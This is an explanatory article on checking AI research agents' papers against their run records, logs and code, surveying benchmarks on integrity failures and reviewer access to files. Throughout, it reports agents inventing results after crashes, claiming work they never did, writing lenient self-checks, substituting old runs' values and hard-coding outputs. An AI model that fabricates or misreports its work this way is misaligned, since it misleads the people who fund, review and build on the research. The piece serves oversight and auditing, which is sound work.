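# Checking an AI agent's research from its run records

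## What does it mean to verify research that an AI agent reports?

An AI research agent is a program that uses a large language model to do research with little or no human help. It starts from a question it is given or chooses, writes code, runs experiments and writes a paper about the results. Verifying such a paper means using evidence other than the agent's own account to establish that the reported results came from the work the paper describes.

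Agents now produce papers faster than people can read them. In 2024, a system called The AI Scientist had already brought the cost of a paper down to about $15. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called FARS that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. The survey concludes that AI systems can often generate plausible research faster than they can prove it correct.

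A reader who doubts a number in a human author's report can at least ask the author how it was produced. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond fabrication* that people who read an agent's report often never see the code, logs or intermediate files, yet use its numbers to decide whether to fund a research direction or adopt a method. Readers have reason to doubt such reports. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents write follow-ups to existing scientific papers, and 114 of the 135 submissions failed an integrity check.

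Verification in this sense is narrower than peer review, because a paper can match its records exactly and still rest on a badly designed experiment. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept this limit for ReAgent, the automated auditor they built. ReAgent tests whether the code and the results of running it support the paper's claims, but not whether the claims are good science.

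### What the agent leaves on disk

Most pipelines go from question to code, runs, analysis and paper, and each step can leave files behind. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, released the records of five complete studies that an ordinary coding agent carried out on a laptop. The agent began each study by writing 15 to 17 candidate questions, scoring them and noting why it dropped the ones it did not choose. It committed its plans to Git, a version-control system that saves snapshots of files, before it ran the experiments that depended on them, so a reader can tell which predictions were made before the results were known.

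Writing the code adds snapshots to the same history. Running the experiments produces configurations, logs, metrics and output files. Fujimura's agent also had to keep the request, response and cost of each call to another AI model. It had to supply a single command for the analysis that regenerates the reported numbers, tables and figures without calling any AI model. The paper came with a list of its claims, which linked each claim to its evidence and marked the exploratory ones. Git tags identified the first draft and the final version.

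In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 working systems and found that 83% released their code but only 38% released random seeds or execution traces. They define a trace as the seed plus the prompts, tool calls, model and outputs that a reader needs to reconstruct what happened. Readers cannot detect an invented result from code alone, because a repository may look plausible even if nobody ran it to get the number in the paper.

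The vocabulary for these records comes mostly from experiment-tracking software. A *run* is one execution of an experiment with a fixed configuration, such as one training job with one random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). Training the same model with three seeds makes three runs. The *run record* stores the run's code version, configuration, data version, metrics, logs, status and times. An *artifact* is a file that a run used or produced, such as a table of results or a trained model.

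A *tracking server* is a database that stores the run records experiments send to it. It has a web interface and an API, which lets other programs query it. MLflow, an open-source tracker, keeps run IDs, times, parameters and metrics in one store and larger artifacts in another. Weights & Biases (W&B), another tracker, gives every run a unique ID and a readable name. According to W&B's *Overview*, two runs may share a name and users can rename a run later, so readers can identify runs much more reliably when a paper cites them by ID.

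Trackers store only what the experiment's code or an automatic logging feature sends them. By default, MLflow writes to a folder on the machine that ran the experiment, where outsiders can't see it.

A *ledger* is a file with one entry per attempted run or per claim, kept in order. If it is *append-only*, people and programs can add entries but cannot change or remove old ones. A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a file. If one digit in a table of results changes, the file's hash changes too. A reader who has the earlier hash can detect the change, but cannot tell from the hash whether the original digit was correct.

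*Provenance* is the recorded path from a reported result back to the run, code and data that produced it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues stress that a number's presence in the agent's files does not establish its provenance. The number may belong to a different experiment, metric or run from the one named in the paper, which makes it a *misattributed number*. An invented number has no source in the files.

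### Why the agent's own summary is not evidence

Agents tend to end a job with a summary in which they report, for example, that the task is complete, that training converged, or that accuracy reached a certain level. The same system wrote the summary and the paper, so the summary repeats the paper's claim without adding support for it.

Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, gave eight small computing tasks to an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with prompts that told it to reflect on its work and criticise it. The agent reported success on all eight. Chen then looked for a finished run and the required files behind each claim, and found them for none. The model is old and eight tasks are very few. This version of the agent was also free to skip logging, so it may have done some of the work without leaving a trace on the server. But someone reading the summaries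 could not tell unlogged work from work never done.

Ding and colleagues say that, at a minimum, the system that produces a claim must not be the only mechanism that accepts it. A conference reviewer with a few hours and a bundle of files meets that condition. So does a rival group with its own computers and some motive to find mistakes, or a funder, who can require before the work begins that the records be handed over.

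Another agent can also verify the research, but how independent it is varies. Fujimura had an OpenAI model do the research and an Anthropic model review it, working on a copy of the files. Lee and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to judge nine agents, including GPT-6 Astra itself, which passed the integrity check more often than any other. A careful reader would want a second judge, although the result doesn't prove favouritism.

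### Five levels of checking

Scientists use the terms "reproducibility" and "replicability" for repeating one another's work, but they define them in conflicting ways. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, uses "reproducibility" when a different team obtains the results with the same experimental setup, and "replicability" when the setup differs too, according to *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023). The ACM previously used the terms the other way round and swapped them to match wider scientific usage, according to *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023). *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) includes a definition by Drummond that reverses the ACM's current distinction: "Reproducibility requires changes; replicability avoids them."

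Even the settled meaning of "reproducibility" is too broad for an audit. It covers both regenerating a table from saved files, which may take a minute, and training all the models again, which may take weeks. It is safer to use plain verbs for what the reader does, such as "regenerate the table" or "retrain the models".

An invented example helps distinguish them. A paper reports that a new training method reaches a mean accuracy of 84.1% over three seeds (83.5, 84.1 and 84.7). The baseline, the existing method it is compared with, reaches 82.9% (82.3, 82.9 and 83.5). The tracking server holds 36 runs: ten configurations of the new method with three seeds each, three baseline runs and three runs that crashed. The two averages in the paper use six of these runs.

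| Level | What the reader needs | What it can expose | What it cannot expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the paper | The paper | Wrong sums, contradictions, conclusions that outrun the numbers | Whether the experiments took place |
| Re-query | Access to the stored run records | Missing or unfinished runs, altered values, runs the paper leaves out | Whether a logged metric measures what its label promises |
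| Recompute | Saved outputs and the analysis code | Mistakes in scoring, averaging, tables and figures | Faults in the experiments that produced the outputs |
| Re-execute | Code, configuration, data and computing power | Results that the recorded code does not produce | Code that does something other than the paper describes |
| Replicate | A clear description of the method, with new code or new data | Results that depend on a bug or on one dataset | Where the original number came from |

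Reading a paper catches more than one might expect. In the invented paper, a reader can confirm that the averages are correct and see that the best baseline seed ties with the new method's worst seed, at 83.5. Psychology has had statcheck for a decade, a program that recalculates p-values from the test statistics printed in a paper. It found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers examined, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues recount. In Chen's paper, one table counts five verified tasks out of eight for a version of the system that checked results only after execution, while another table counts six. But reading the invented paper would not reveal that the new method had nine other configurations.

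One way to verify a report is to re-query the server, which means fetching the stored records again and comparing them with the report, without running anything. This check is limited by what the records can establish. Ding and colleagues point out that a tracker does not establish that the code computed a metric on the part of the data named in the paper. Suppose the hypothetical agent's script had measured accuracy on the training data and logged it as test accuracy. The server would return 84.1, the same figure as in the paper, so the comparison would miss the error.

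If each run saved its model's predictions, the reader can recompute the logged scores by comparing those predictions with the correct answers, and see whether they come to 83.5, 84.1 and 84.7. The reviewing agent in Fujimura's project regenerated the numbers in all five first drafts and got the reported values every time. Its main objections concerned interpretation. One study tested whether satellite data helped to match similar wetlands, and scrambled versions of the data changed the result about as much as the real data did. The draft's abstract still presented the improvement without the qualification that the agent's own plan called for. Recomputing the numbers had not revealed this problem, which the reviewer found by comparing the abstract with the plan and the control results. The agent that wrote the draft then revised it to say that the result was not established.

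Re-executing research means running its experiments again from the recorded code, configuration and data. This can reproduce the reported numbers even when the code does not do what the paper claims. Of the 96 agent-written repositories that Shen and colleagues were able to audit, 33 reproduced their reported numbers, but in eight of those the code did not match the paper's claims. In the extreme case, a result is typed directly into a script, which prints it on every run. Anyone who re-executes an agent's work therefore has to read the code as well.

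Failure to verify a result does not by itself show that the result is false. In one repository, Shen and colleagues' auditor obtained 30.66 on a measure of image quality where the paper reported 32.24. The file that should have contained the trained model was a web page, so only the final evaluation could run. They classed the case as blocked rather than mismatched, and they had already set aside another 92 repositories as unverifiable because reports, code, data or models were missing. Alfaqeeh and colleagues urge the same restraint with single numbers, since human annotators traced most of those that their automatic checker could not verify.

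Replicating means testing the same claim with independently written code or new data. It can reveal errors that rerunning the original code would repeat. Ding and colleagues give an example from 2024 in which language models stood in for human subjects in simulated social experiments. The effects pointed in the right direction but were systematically too large. Such a study can have complete logs and code that runs perfectly, because the error comes from the models' responses, and only a comparison with real people reveals it.

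But replication can also succeed for a claim whose original evidence was worthless. If another group writes its own code for the invented method and finds a gain of about one point, there is more reason to think the method works, but the result doesn't show whether the agent's 84.1 came from the three runs the paper describes. A reader has to check the run records to find that out.

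## What goes wrong between an agent's runs and its paper?

An agent's paper may describe an experiment the agent skipped, report an old setting after the agent changed it, or include a number copied from the wrong file. Much of the evidence on how often this happens comes from *Into the Unknown*, an October 2026 benchmark in which 114 of 135 agent-written papers failed an integrity check. Lee and colleagues released the agents' working directories and the judge's reasons for each verdict, so other researchers could search the files for the source of individual numbers.

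### Nine agents on fifteen open problems

The benchmark's 15 problems come from ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories. Each scientist proposed studies that follow up on their own papers and that, as far as they knew, nobody had published. One problem is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. All the experiments are computational, so an agent can carry out a whole study in code.

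The agents received the original paper with its code and data, had no time limit and could use the internet. If an agent stopped before it judged its submission complete, the researchers restarted it, up to five times. The instructions gave the conditions for passing, including the rule that numbers in the paper must trace to an entry in the logs.

An LLM judge, a language model instructed to assess a submission against stated criteria, then applied three gates. The integrity gate tests whether the paper describes the work honestly, for example whether the method in the text matches the code. The completeness gate covers the required files, and the last gate tests whether the work meets the standard the scientist set. A submission passes a gate only if it meets all of that gate's criteria. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded each submission four times, and a criterion counted as met only if at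 least three gradings marked it as met.

Twenty-one submissions passed the integrity gate. One of them, by GPT-6 Astra, was also complete. None met the scientist's standard, so none passed all three gates. The agents differed widely on integrity, as these figures from Lee and colleagues and Alfaqeeh and colleagues show:

| Agent | Submissions passing the integrity gate (of 15) | Integrity criteria met | Median run time (hours) |
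|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 5.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 65% | 19.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% | 7.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57% | 5.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54% | 13.9 |

The all-or-nothing rule makes the headline result look worse than the individual marks. Submissions had about 18 integrity criteria on average, and agents failed about a fifth of all the criteria. If 90% were enough to pass, GPT-6 Astra would have 13 passes, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 would have nine each. But the other six agents would still have none, so the strict rule can't explain their results.

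Some of the spread in pass rates between models may come from the software they ran in. Each model ran in its own agent program, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that an automatic completion check broke down much more often for some of the Claude agents than for others. The pass rates also depend on the judge. In a sample of 30 submissions, a second judge passed twice as many as the first.

If a reader knows which agent wrote a paper, the length of the run adds little information about the paper's integrity. The slower agents in the table tend to do worse, and submissions that passed the integrity gate had taken a median of 2.3 hours, against 9.2 hours for those that failed. Long runs could lower integrity because they produce more files and more chances to mix them up. To test this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues regressed the integrity score on the logarithm of run time. Without controls, longer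 runs had clearly lower scores, with a coefficient of −5.21. After controlling for the agent and the problem, the coefficient shrank to −0.61, with a standard error of 1.12. A small effect in either direction remains possible, but most of the original association came from the weaker agents also being slower. Lee and colleagues used a different statistic and also found no meaningful association when they compared runs by the same agent.

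### Which criteria the papers fail

A failed integrity check could mean that an agent invented its data or that it got the number of training rounds wrong. To separate these, Alfaqeeh and colleagues broke down the judge's verdicts by criterion. Agreement between the code and the paper failed most often, in 52% of the verdicts on it. Number traceability, meaning that reported values can be traced to recorded outputs, failed in 38%. Agents also broke the rules on disclosing what they had held fixed (32%), following the method they had stated in advance (27%) and describing what they had run (26%).

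The judge almost never found outright cheating. It found hard-coded values, meaning results typed into the code instead of computed, in 1% of its verdicts on that criterion. The rate was 1% for improper use of outside code and 5% for selective reporting, although an agent that leaves out unfavourable runs may also leave little evidence for a judge to find.

Typical failures look minor. One paper gave 400 training epochs (passes through the training data) where the logs showed 320. Another reported ten seeds when the agent had run nine. A third described an "identical schedule" across conditions whose schedules differed in the records. A fourth described a model term that the final simulation never applied. The agents had done something close to what they wrote, but a reader who relied on the text would run a different experiment.

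Agents differed even more on the criterion comparing code and paper than on the overall score. GPT-6 Astra never failed it, GPT-5.6 Sol failed it 16% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 failed it 28% of the time, and the other six failed it between 56% and 84% of the time.

The problems look worse when counted by submission. Lee and colleagues found a mismatch between paper and code in 90 of the 135 submissions and numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence in 85. In 68, about half, the agent claimed to have completed work that it had not done, which is hard to explain as mere carelessness with details. Only two submissions presented hard-coded results as computed.

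The agents' step-by-step records show how some of these errors arise. Lee and colleagues read 64 of them and found that in 58 the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four variants of a method at two settings, but the program it wrote to launch the runs included them at only one. The agent then wrote a completion checker that took its list of expected runs from the launcher instead of from the plan. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. The agent kept relying on this checker in its later reviews.

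In another study, on quantum simulation, the agent skipped the runs that needed the most compute because it reasoned that they would give the same results as runs it already had. The script that filled in the paper's numbers copied the values from the earlier runs. The agent recorded the substitution in its log of attempts, but the task required the runs themselves. GLM-5.3 went further. While the first of four reference configurations was still running, it wrote that it had run and cross-checked all four. The first run later failed.

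The records are often incomplete. The instructions required files and records such as a dated plan written before the evaluation, training logs for each seed and a list of attempted work, but in 128 of the 135 submissions some of these were missing or inadequate. Such gaps make a paper harder for an outsider to check, even if the agent was honest.

### Tracing 256 numbers by hand

The judge assesses whole criteria, so its verdicts don't show where an unsupported number came from. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore took 256 numbers from 18 submissions and searched the agent's files for the source of each.

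In the first round, one annotator labelled 184 numbers while the team settled its labelling rules. For the second, the team drew 72 numbers from eight submissions it had not used before. Annotators saw each number highlighted in its passage, along with the three entries in the result files that matched it best. They could open other files but did not see the verdicts of the team's automatic checker.

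Each number received one of four labels:

- *Traceable* means that a recorded result gives this value for the quantity the paper describes.
- *Wrong source* means that the value occurs in the files only for a different experiment, metric, run, dataset or statistic.
- *Not found* means that nothing in the available files supports the value.
- *Not a claim* covers settings, such as a chosen threshold, and numbers extracted by mistake.

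A second annotator independently labelled 48 of the 72 numbers in the later round, and the two annotators agreed on 94% of them. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.89. It was 0.75 before the first annotator changed four labels that an AI-assisted review found to conflict with the written rules. The second annotator had already chosen the revised label in all four cases, which makes the corrections easier to accept.

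The labels from the first round are less reliable. When the annotator relabelled 20 of those numbers without seeing the original labels, only 15 got the same label. Every change was towards "wrong source", so the original labels were, if anything, too lenient. Both annotators were also members of the research team.

Of the 256 numbers, 158 were traceable and 45 were not claims. The other 53, a quarter of the 211 claims, lacked proper support. Of these, 47 came from the wrong source and six were not found. The unsupported share in the papers as a whole is probably higher, because the sample deliberately included many numbers that the automatic checker had already matched to a source. To correct for this, the researchers gave more weight to the kinds of numbers they had sampled less heavily. Wrong-source numbers then made up 81% of the unsupported ones, compared with 89% in the raw count. Because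 only six numbers were not found, changing a few labels would move either figure noticeably.

The sample contains only numbers with a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, because whole numbers are mostly counts and years. It therefore doesn't include errors like 320 epochs reported as 400. The labels concern reported results, and the judge's verdicts remain the main evidence about how agents misdescribe their methods.

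The wrong-source numbers followed a few recurring patterns, with these examples from Alfaqeeh and colleagues:

| Pattern | What the paper reported | What the value was in the files |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | The standard deviation, 0.0453, of a different run |
| Wrong model | A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The fidelity of the baseline |
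| Wrong aggregation | A mean error over three seeds | The error for a single seed, or an absolute error in place of a relative one |
| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for a control that used raw inputs | The error, 0.1437, of a version with a learned encoder |
| Unrelated line | A multiplier of 1.57 for the number of quantum gates | A step that took 1.57 seconds |
| Setting instead of result | A result of 0.1000 for an encoder | A value in a training configuration |

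Some of these mistakes matter more than others. Reporting one seed's result as the mean of three may barely change the number, but it hides how much the results vary between seeds. Crediting the new method with the baseline's score can reverse the paper's conclusion.

### Misattributed or invented?

Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that agents in this benchmark mostly did the work, recorded the results and then reported some of them as something else. Software might prevent much of this confusion by inserting numbers into the paper directly from labelled result files, so that the agent never retypes them. If agents were inventing results, readers would instead need ways to detect the inventions.

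The count of 47 against six is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it looks, because an agent's files hold so many values that an invented number will usually match one of them by accident. Alfaqeeh and colleagues showed this themselves by altering the last digits of reported numbers, which made every altered number wrong. Of these, 88% still matched something in the files, almost exactly the raw share of unsupported numbers that the annotators labelled "wrong source". The split could have been similar even if agents had made up all 53 unsupported numbers.

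The values that the papers' numbers matched are better evidence of misattribution. In most of the recurring patterns, the matched value is closely related to the claimed result, such as the same metric for the baseline or for a single seed. Only a few numbers matched something unrelated, like the timer. An agent could plausibly report the baseline's fidelity by mistake, but it seems much less likely to mistake seconds for quantum gates. However, result files often contain many similar values for similar quantities, so an invented number could also match a related result by chance. Misattribution is probably more common than invention in this sample, although 81% may overstate its share.

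The label "not found" also doesn't prove that an agent invented a number. Some of the six numbers were quoted from earlier literature, so the agent's own experiments would not have produced them. Others appear to be values the agent calculated while writing and never saved, such as a ratio of two logged results. A few had no candidate source, but they could also have come from a calculation that left no file. To settle such a case, a reader would need the missing calculation or a record of what the agent did when it wrote the sentence.

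### The 2025 finding of widespread fabrication

Earlier evidence pointed more directly to invented results. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reported that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of cases. Researchers still cite that figure, but it comes from ten of the benchmark's 201 machine-learning tasks, all carried out by one agent, Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of the ten, an LLM judge found that the reported results were based on synthetic or placeholder data.

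In the execution logs, fabrication tended to happen after the agent's program crashed or when the agent couldn't get required software to work. Instead of reporting the failure, the agent made up plausible results and carried on, even when it had been explicitly instructed not to.

Chen and colleagues also examined papers from two complete research systems. LLM judges flagged problems, and people verified them. For each system, faked results appeared in more than half of the ten tasks, and more than half also had papers describing methods that were not in the code. For example, one paper claimed to use reinforcement learning when the program had none.

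The 80% from 2025 and the two similar figures from 2026 measure different things. The 2025 figure is the share of ten tasks that had synthetic or placeholder results. In *Into the Unknown*, 84% of submissions failed at least one integrity criterion, but a failure could be as minor as a wrong seed count. The 81% from the hand-labelled sample is a share of only the unsupported numbers, and most numbers in that sample were supported.

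In both the 2025 and 2026 benchmarks, agents often described methods that their code did not carry out. Invented data was common in the 2025 tasks, but the judge in 2026 rarely found hard-coded results. Newer agents are better at getting experiments to run, so they have fewer failures to cover up. They also had prepared code, ample computing power and repeated chances to finish. Because the benchmarks used different agents and different tasks, we can't tell from them how much of the difference comes from better models and how much from easier conditions. The 68 submissions with false claims of completed work suggest that agents still cover up missing experiments.

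The hand-labelling could also miss the kind of fabrication that Chen and colleagues described. Suppose an agent's experiment crashes, and the agent writes a script that generates convincing accuracy scores and saves them to a results file. If the paper quotes those scores correctly, an annotator who compares the paper with the file will label them all traceable. To detect the fabrication, the annotator would have to read the script or the crash log.

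## Do reviewers catch more errors when they can see the logs and code?

A reviewer who receives only the paper cannot open a script that generated fake scores or the log of a crashed run. Even with those files, the reviewer may miss the problem, because reading them takes time and some idea of where to look. In each of three studies from 2025 and 2026, people or models that examined the files found serious problems that are hard or impossible to detect from the paper. But most of the reviewers were language models, and only the earliest study gave one reviewer the same instructions with and without the files.

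### Flaws that leave no mark on the paper

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two open-source systems that take a research project from idea to paper, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both systems date from 2025 and ran on models that newer ones have long overtaken, so their error rates are mainly of historical interest. The flaws themselves are not specific to old models. Luo and colleagues looked for four:

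- *Inappropriate benchmark selection*: the system tests its method on datasets where high scores are easy to get.
- *Data leakage*: information from the test data gets into training and inflates the test score.
- *Metric misuse*: the system reports the measure that flatters its result instead of the one that suits the question.
- *Post-hoc selection*: the system tries several variants, looks at their test scores and reports the winner.

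The researchers tested whether the systems did these things unprompted by inventing a task that no model was likely to have seen in training. The systems had to build a classifier that accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule. The researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random to detect leakage. A classifier that has learned the rule perfectly should then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score suggests leakage.

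The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. In these runs it had used a small part of the supplied data or made up its own dataset, but had not trained on the test labels. Its papers sometimes failed to mention the change in data, so a reader would see an excellent result on what appeared to be the standard test.

Post-hoc selection was common in both The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory. In each system, the step that picked the most promising of several experiments had access to their test scores. Luo and colleagues gave this step five candidates, then reversed the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that candidate before the reversal, but chose it in 49% of 200 trials afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

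The researchers then tested whether an auditor could detect the four flaws. For each flaw, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it. The systems had produced few or no examples of leakage and metric misuse, so the researchers planted these themselves. To plant a leak, for instance, they changed the code so that the training data included the test set, and edited the logs to match.

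The auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, received a description of the task, rules for spotting the flaw, and either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code. It then answered yes or no. The table shows results for the paper alone before each arrow and for the paper with logs and code after it. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flawed projects the auditor caught with the share of projects it flagged that were in fact flawed.

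| Flaw | Accuracy | F1 | Flawed projects flagged | Sound projects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 57.5% → 72.5% | 0.61 → 0.76 | 67% → 87% | 52% → 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% → 80.0% | 0.46 → 0.81 | 47% → 83% | 56% → 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% → 73.5% | 0.45 → 0.74 | 42% → 76% | 44% → 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% → 70.0% | 0.41 → 0.69 | 32% → 67% | 25% → 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% → 74.0% | 0.48 → 0.75 | 47% → 78% | 44% → 30% |

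Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. With only the paper, the auditor flagged flawed projects barely more often than sound ones. With the files, it distinguished them much better, but it still accused 30% of the sound projects. If one paper in ten had a given flaw, an auditor with these overall rates would make about 8 correct accusations and 27 false ones per 100 papers, so a person would have to check each accusation before acting on it.

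Luo and colleagues used Fisher's exact test to measure how easily chance could produce differences this large. They report p-values below 10⁻⁷ for all four flaws after correcting for the number of tests, but their accuracy figures support a value that small only for leakage. With 200 projects in each condition, the p-value before any correction is roughly 0.002 for the gain on benchmark selection and roughly 0.001 for the gain on post-hoc selection. All four improvements remain statistically significant, but the evidence for some is much weaker than reported.

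The large gain for leakage also comes partly from the study's design. The researchers describe changing the code and logs of the leaky projects, but not the papers. If the papers stayed the same, an auditor reading only the papers could do no better than chance. Real leakage can leave a clue in the paper, such as an implausibly high score.

Reviewers can find leakage in the code that splits the data into training and test sets. They can find post-hoc selection by comparing the experiments in the logs with those in the paper. The logs can also show which datasets and metrics the agent considered before it chose. Luo and colleagues say that logs help most in detecting problems with selection and metrics, and that code adds more for detecting faulty implementations. But their results give only the combined effect of logs and code, so a conference can't use them to tell how much worse reviewers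 would do if it required only one.

Another result suggests that logs alone would not be enough. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites work in which automated verifiers with execution logs detected nearly all planted execution failures, but fewer of the inconsistencies between paper and code. Shen and colleagues point out that the auditing method of Luo and colleagues doesn't explicitly test for such inconsistencies. Yet consistency between paper and code was the criterion that papers in *Into the Unknown* failed most often.

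### Papers that score well until someone opens the files

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of review on papers by newer agents. The papers came from its benchmark, ResearchArena, in which the coding agents Codex (running GPT-5.4), Kimi Code (K2.5) and Claude Code (Opus 4.6) each made three attempts at a paper in each of 13 areas of computer science. This gave 117 papers.

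The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated system that reads only the manuscript, scored each paper on the 0–10 scale of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The three agents then reviewed every paper, including their own, with read-only access to the code, logs and results. They had instructions to compare every number in the paper's tables with the results file, look for signs of real training in the logs, and check that the code implemented the stated method. Contradictions between the paper and the results were grounds for automatic rejection.

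Two of the researchers also inspected each paper together with its files and its automated reviews. They recorded three kinds of failure: papers that contradicted their own results, code or settings; experiments too small to support much of a conclusion; and planned experiments that the agent never ran.

| Agent | Score from paper alone | Score with files | Paper contradicts files | Underpowered | Planned work missing |
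|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 26% | 18% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 41% | 21% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 82% | 33% |

When reviewers saw only the papers, Claude Code's scored about the same as an average human submission to ICLR in 2025 (5.42), and about half a point above Codex's. When reviewers could also see the logs and code, that lead nearly disappeared. Codex's papers were modest, and many were presented as pilot studies, but they rarely contradicted the logs and code. Kimi Code sometimes invented results or reported baselines it had never run.

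The two kinds of review also gave different results on which topics the agents handled well. Kimi Code's papers in areas that needed a graphics processor (GPU), such as computer vision, scored 0.20 higher than its other papers when the reviewer saw only the text, but 0.50 lower when reviewers had the files. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents can write more polished papers in these well-established fields but have more trouble getting the experiments to run.

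Readers can catch some of the three failures without the files. A careful reader can often see from the paper that an experiment used one small dataset or a single seed. Fake references appeared in 72% of Kimi Code's papers, and anyone can check for these in a literature database. The files matter most for catching contradictions and missing experiments. A reader needs the plan to know that an agent dropped a planned comparison, and the code or logs to know that a reported baseline never ran.

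The fall in scores can't be attributed to access alone, because the reviews with files came from different reviewers who had stricter instructions and could give only even-numbered scores. Some papers scored higher when reviewers had the files. One by Claude Code, about errors in software that matches duplicate records, rose from 3.90 to 5.33.

The Stanford reviewer is also a weak baseline. On average, it scored ICLR papers that human reviewers had accepted only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, while the gap in the human scores was 1.52 points. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), it caught 40.7% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers, while a system called Skepthical caught about 30 percentage points more. A better reviewer might have rated the agents' papers lower from the manuscripts alone. To isolate the effect of the files, the same three agents would have to review the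 papers without them, with otherwise identical instructions.

### Turning objections into tests

The largest body of evidence comes from a project in which agents reviewed one another's work. For twelve weeks in 2026, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents that posted studies to a shared preprint server. *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, describes the project, and *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises its results. People provided the hardware, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

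The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,000 per study, to the output files behind them. Maier reports that agents also audited published work by recomputing headline findings from the saved outputs, and that they reproduced every claim they tested. This is a much better result than in *Into the Unknown*, where many numbers came from the wrong source, although the two projects checked different things.

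A correct number can still come from a worthless experiment. The agents discovered this when one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research in the final week. The journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65 in model charges, less than four cents each. Its usual referees were language models that read only the text. When the journal ran out of credits and the referees stopped, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions.

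Within 15 minutes it had found a serious problem in each. In one study, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, the prompt contained the functions the model was supposed to discover. In the third, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Recomputing the third study's results from its saved outputs could have confirmed the paper's numbers, because the script had already changed those outputs.

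Less than two minutes after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission. It found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

These cases are striking, but there are only a few of them. The journal also ran a more systematic test on 16 flawed drafts and their corrected versions. Referees who saw only the text caught the flaw in 11 of the flawed drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected versions. The auditor that Luo and colleagues gave only the paper also objected to flawed and corrected work at almost the same rate.

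The corrected versions disclosed the limitation, which seems to have prompted the repeated objections. According to the editor, referees who see only the text "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". An objection to a disclosed weakness may still be scientifically reasonable. But if referees punish disclosure as much as concealment, an agent trying to get published has little reason to disclose weaknesses.

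Referees' objections are much more useful when someone can test them. A guest editor turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data deposited with the papers. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. An editor who rejected papers based only on major criticisms would have been wrong about the headline conclusion in about half of the cases, and would have missed the minor criticisms that overturned it. The scripts could also contain mistakes, so an overturned conclusion should be checked again before anyone retracts a paper.

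The same limits apply to the project's best-known result. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the agents produced more rigorous research than humans. As Maier explains, this finding comes from two Gemini models, which read the text of 202 agent papers and 202 matched human preprints. They rated the agents' experimental rigour about two points higher on a ten-point scale. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory, and the models never checked whether the underlying experiments were sound. In a separate test, all 21 hosted text-only judge configurations failed a simple check using papers with scrambled words.

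Some errors were visible without the logs or code. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was no effect, a mistake that anyone with basic statistical training can spot from the abstract. In another case, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which occur when a program sends too many requests to a model, as a "collapse" in the model's ability to improve itself. A reader of the paper might question such a sudden collapse, but the error messages would show what caused it.

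### Better access or more effort?

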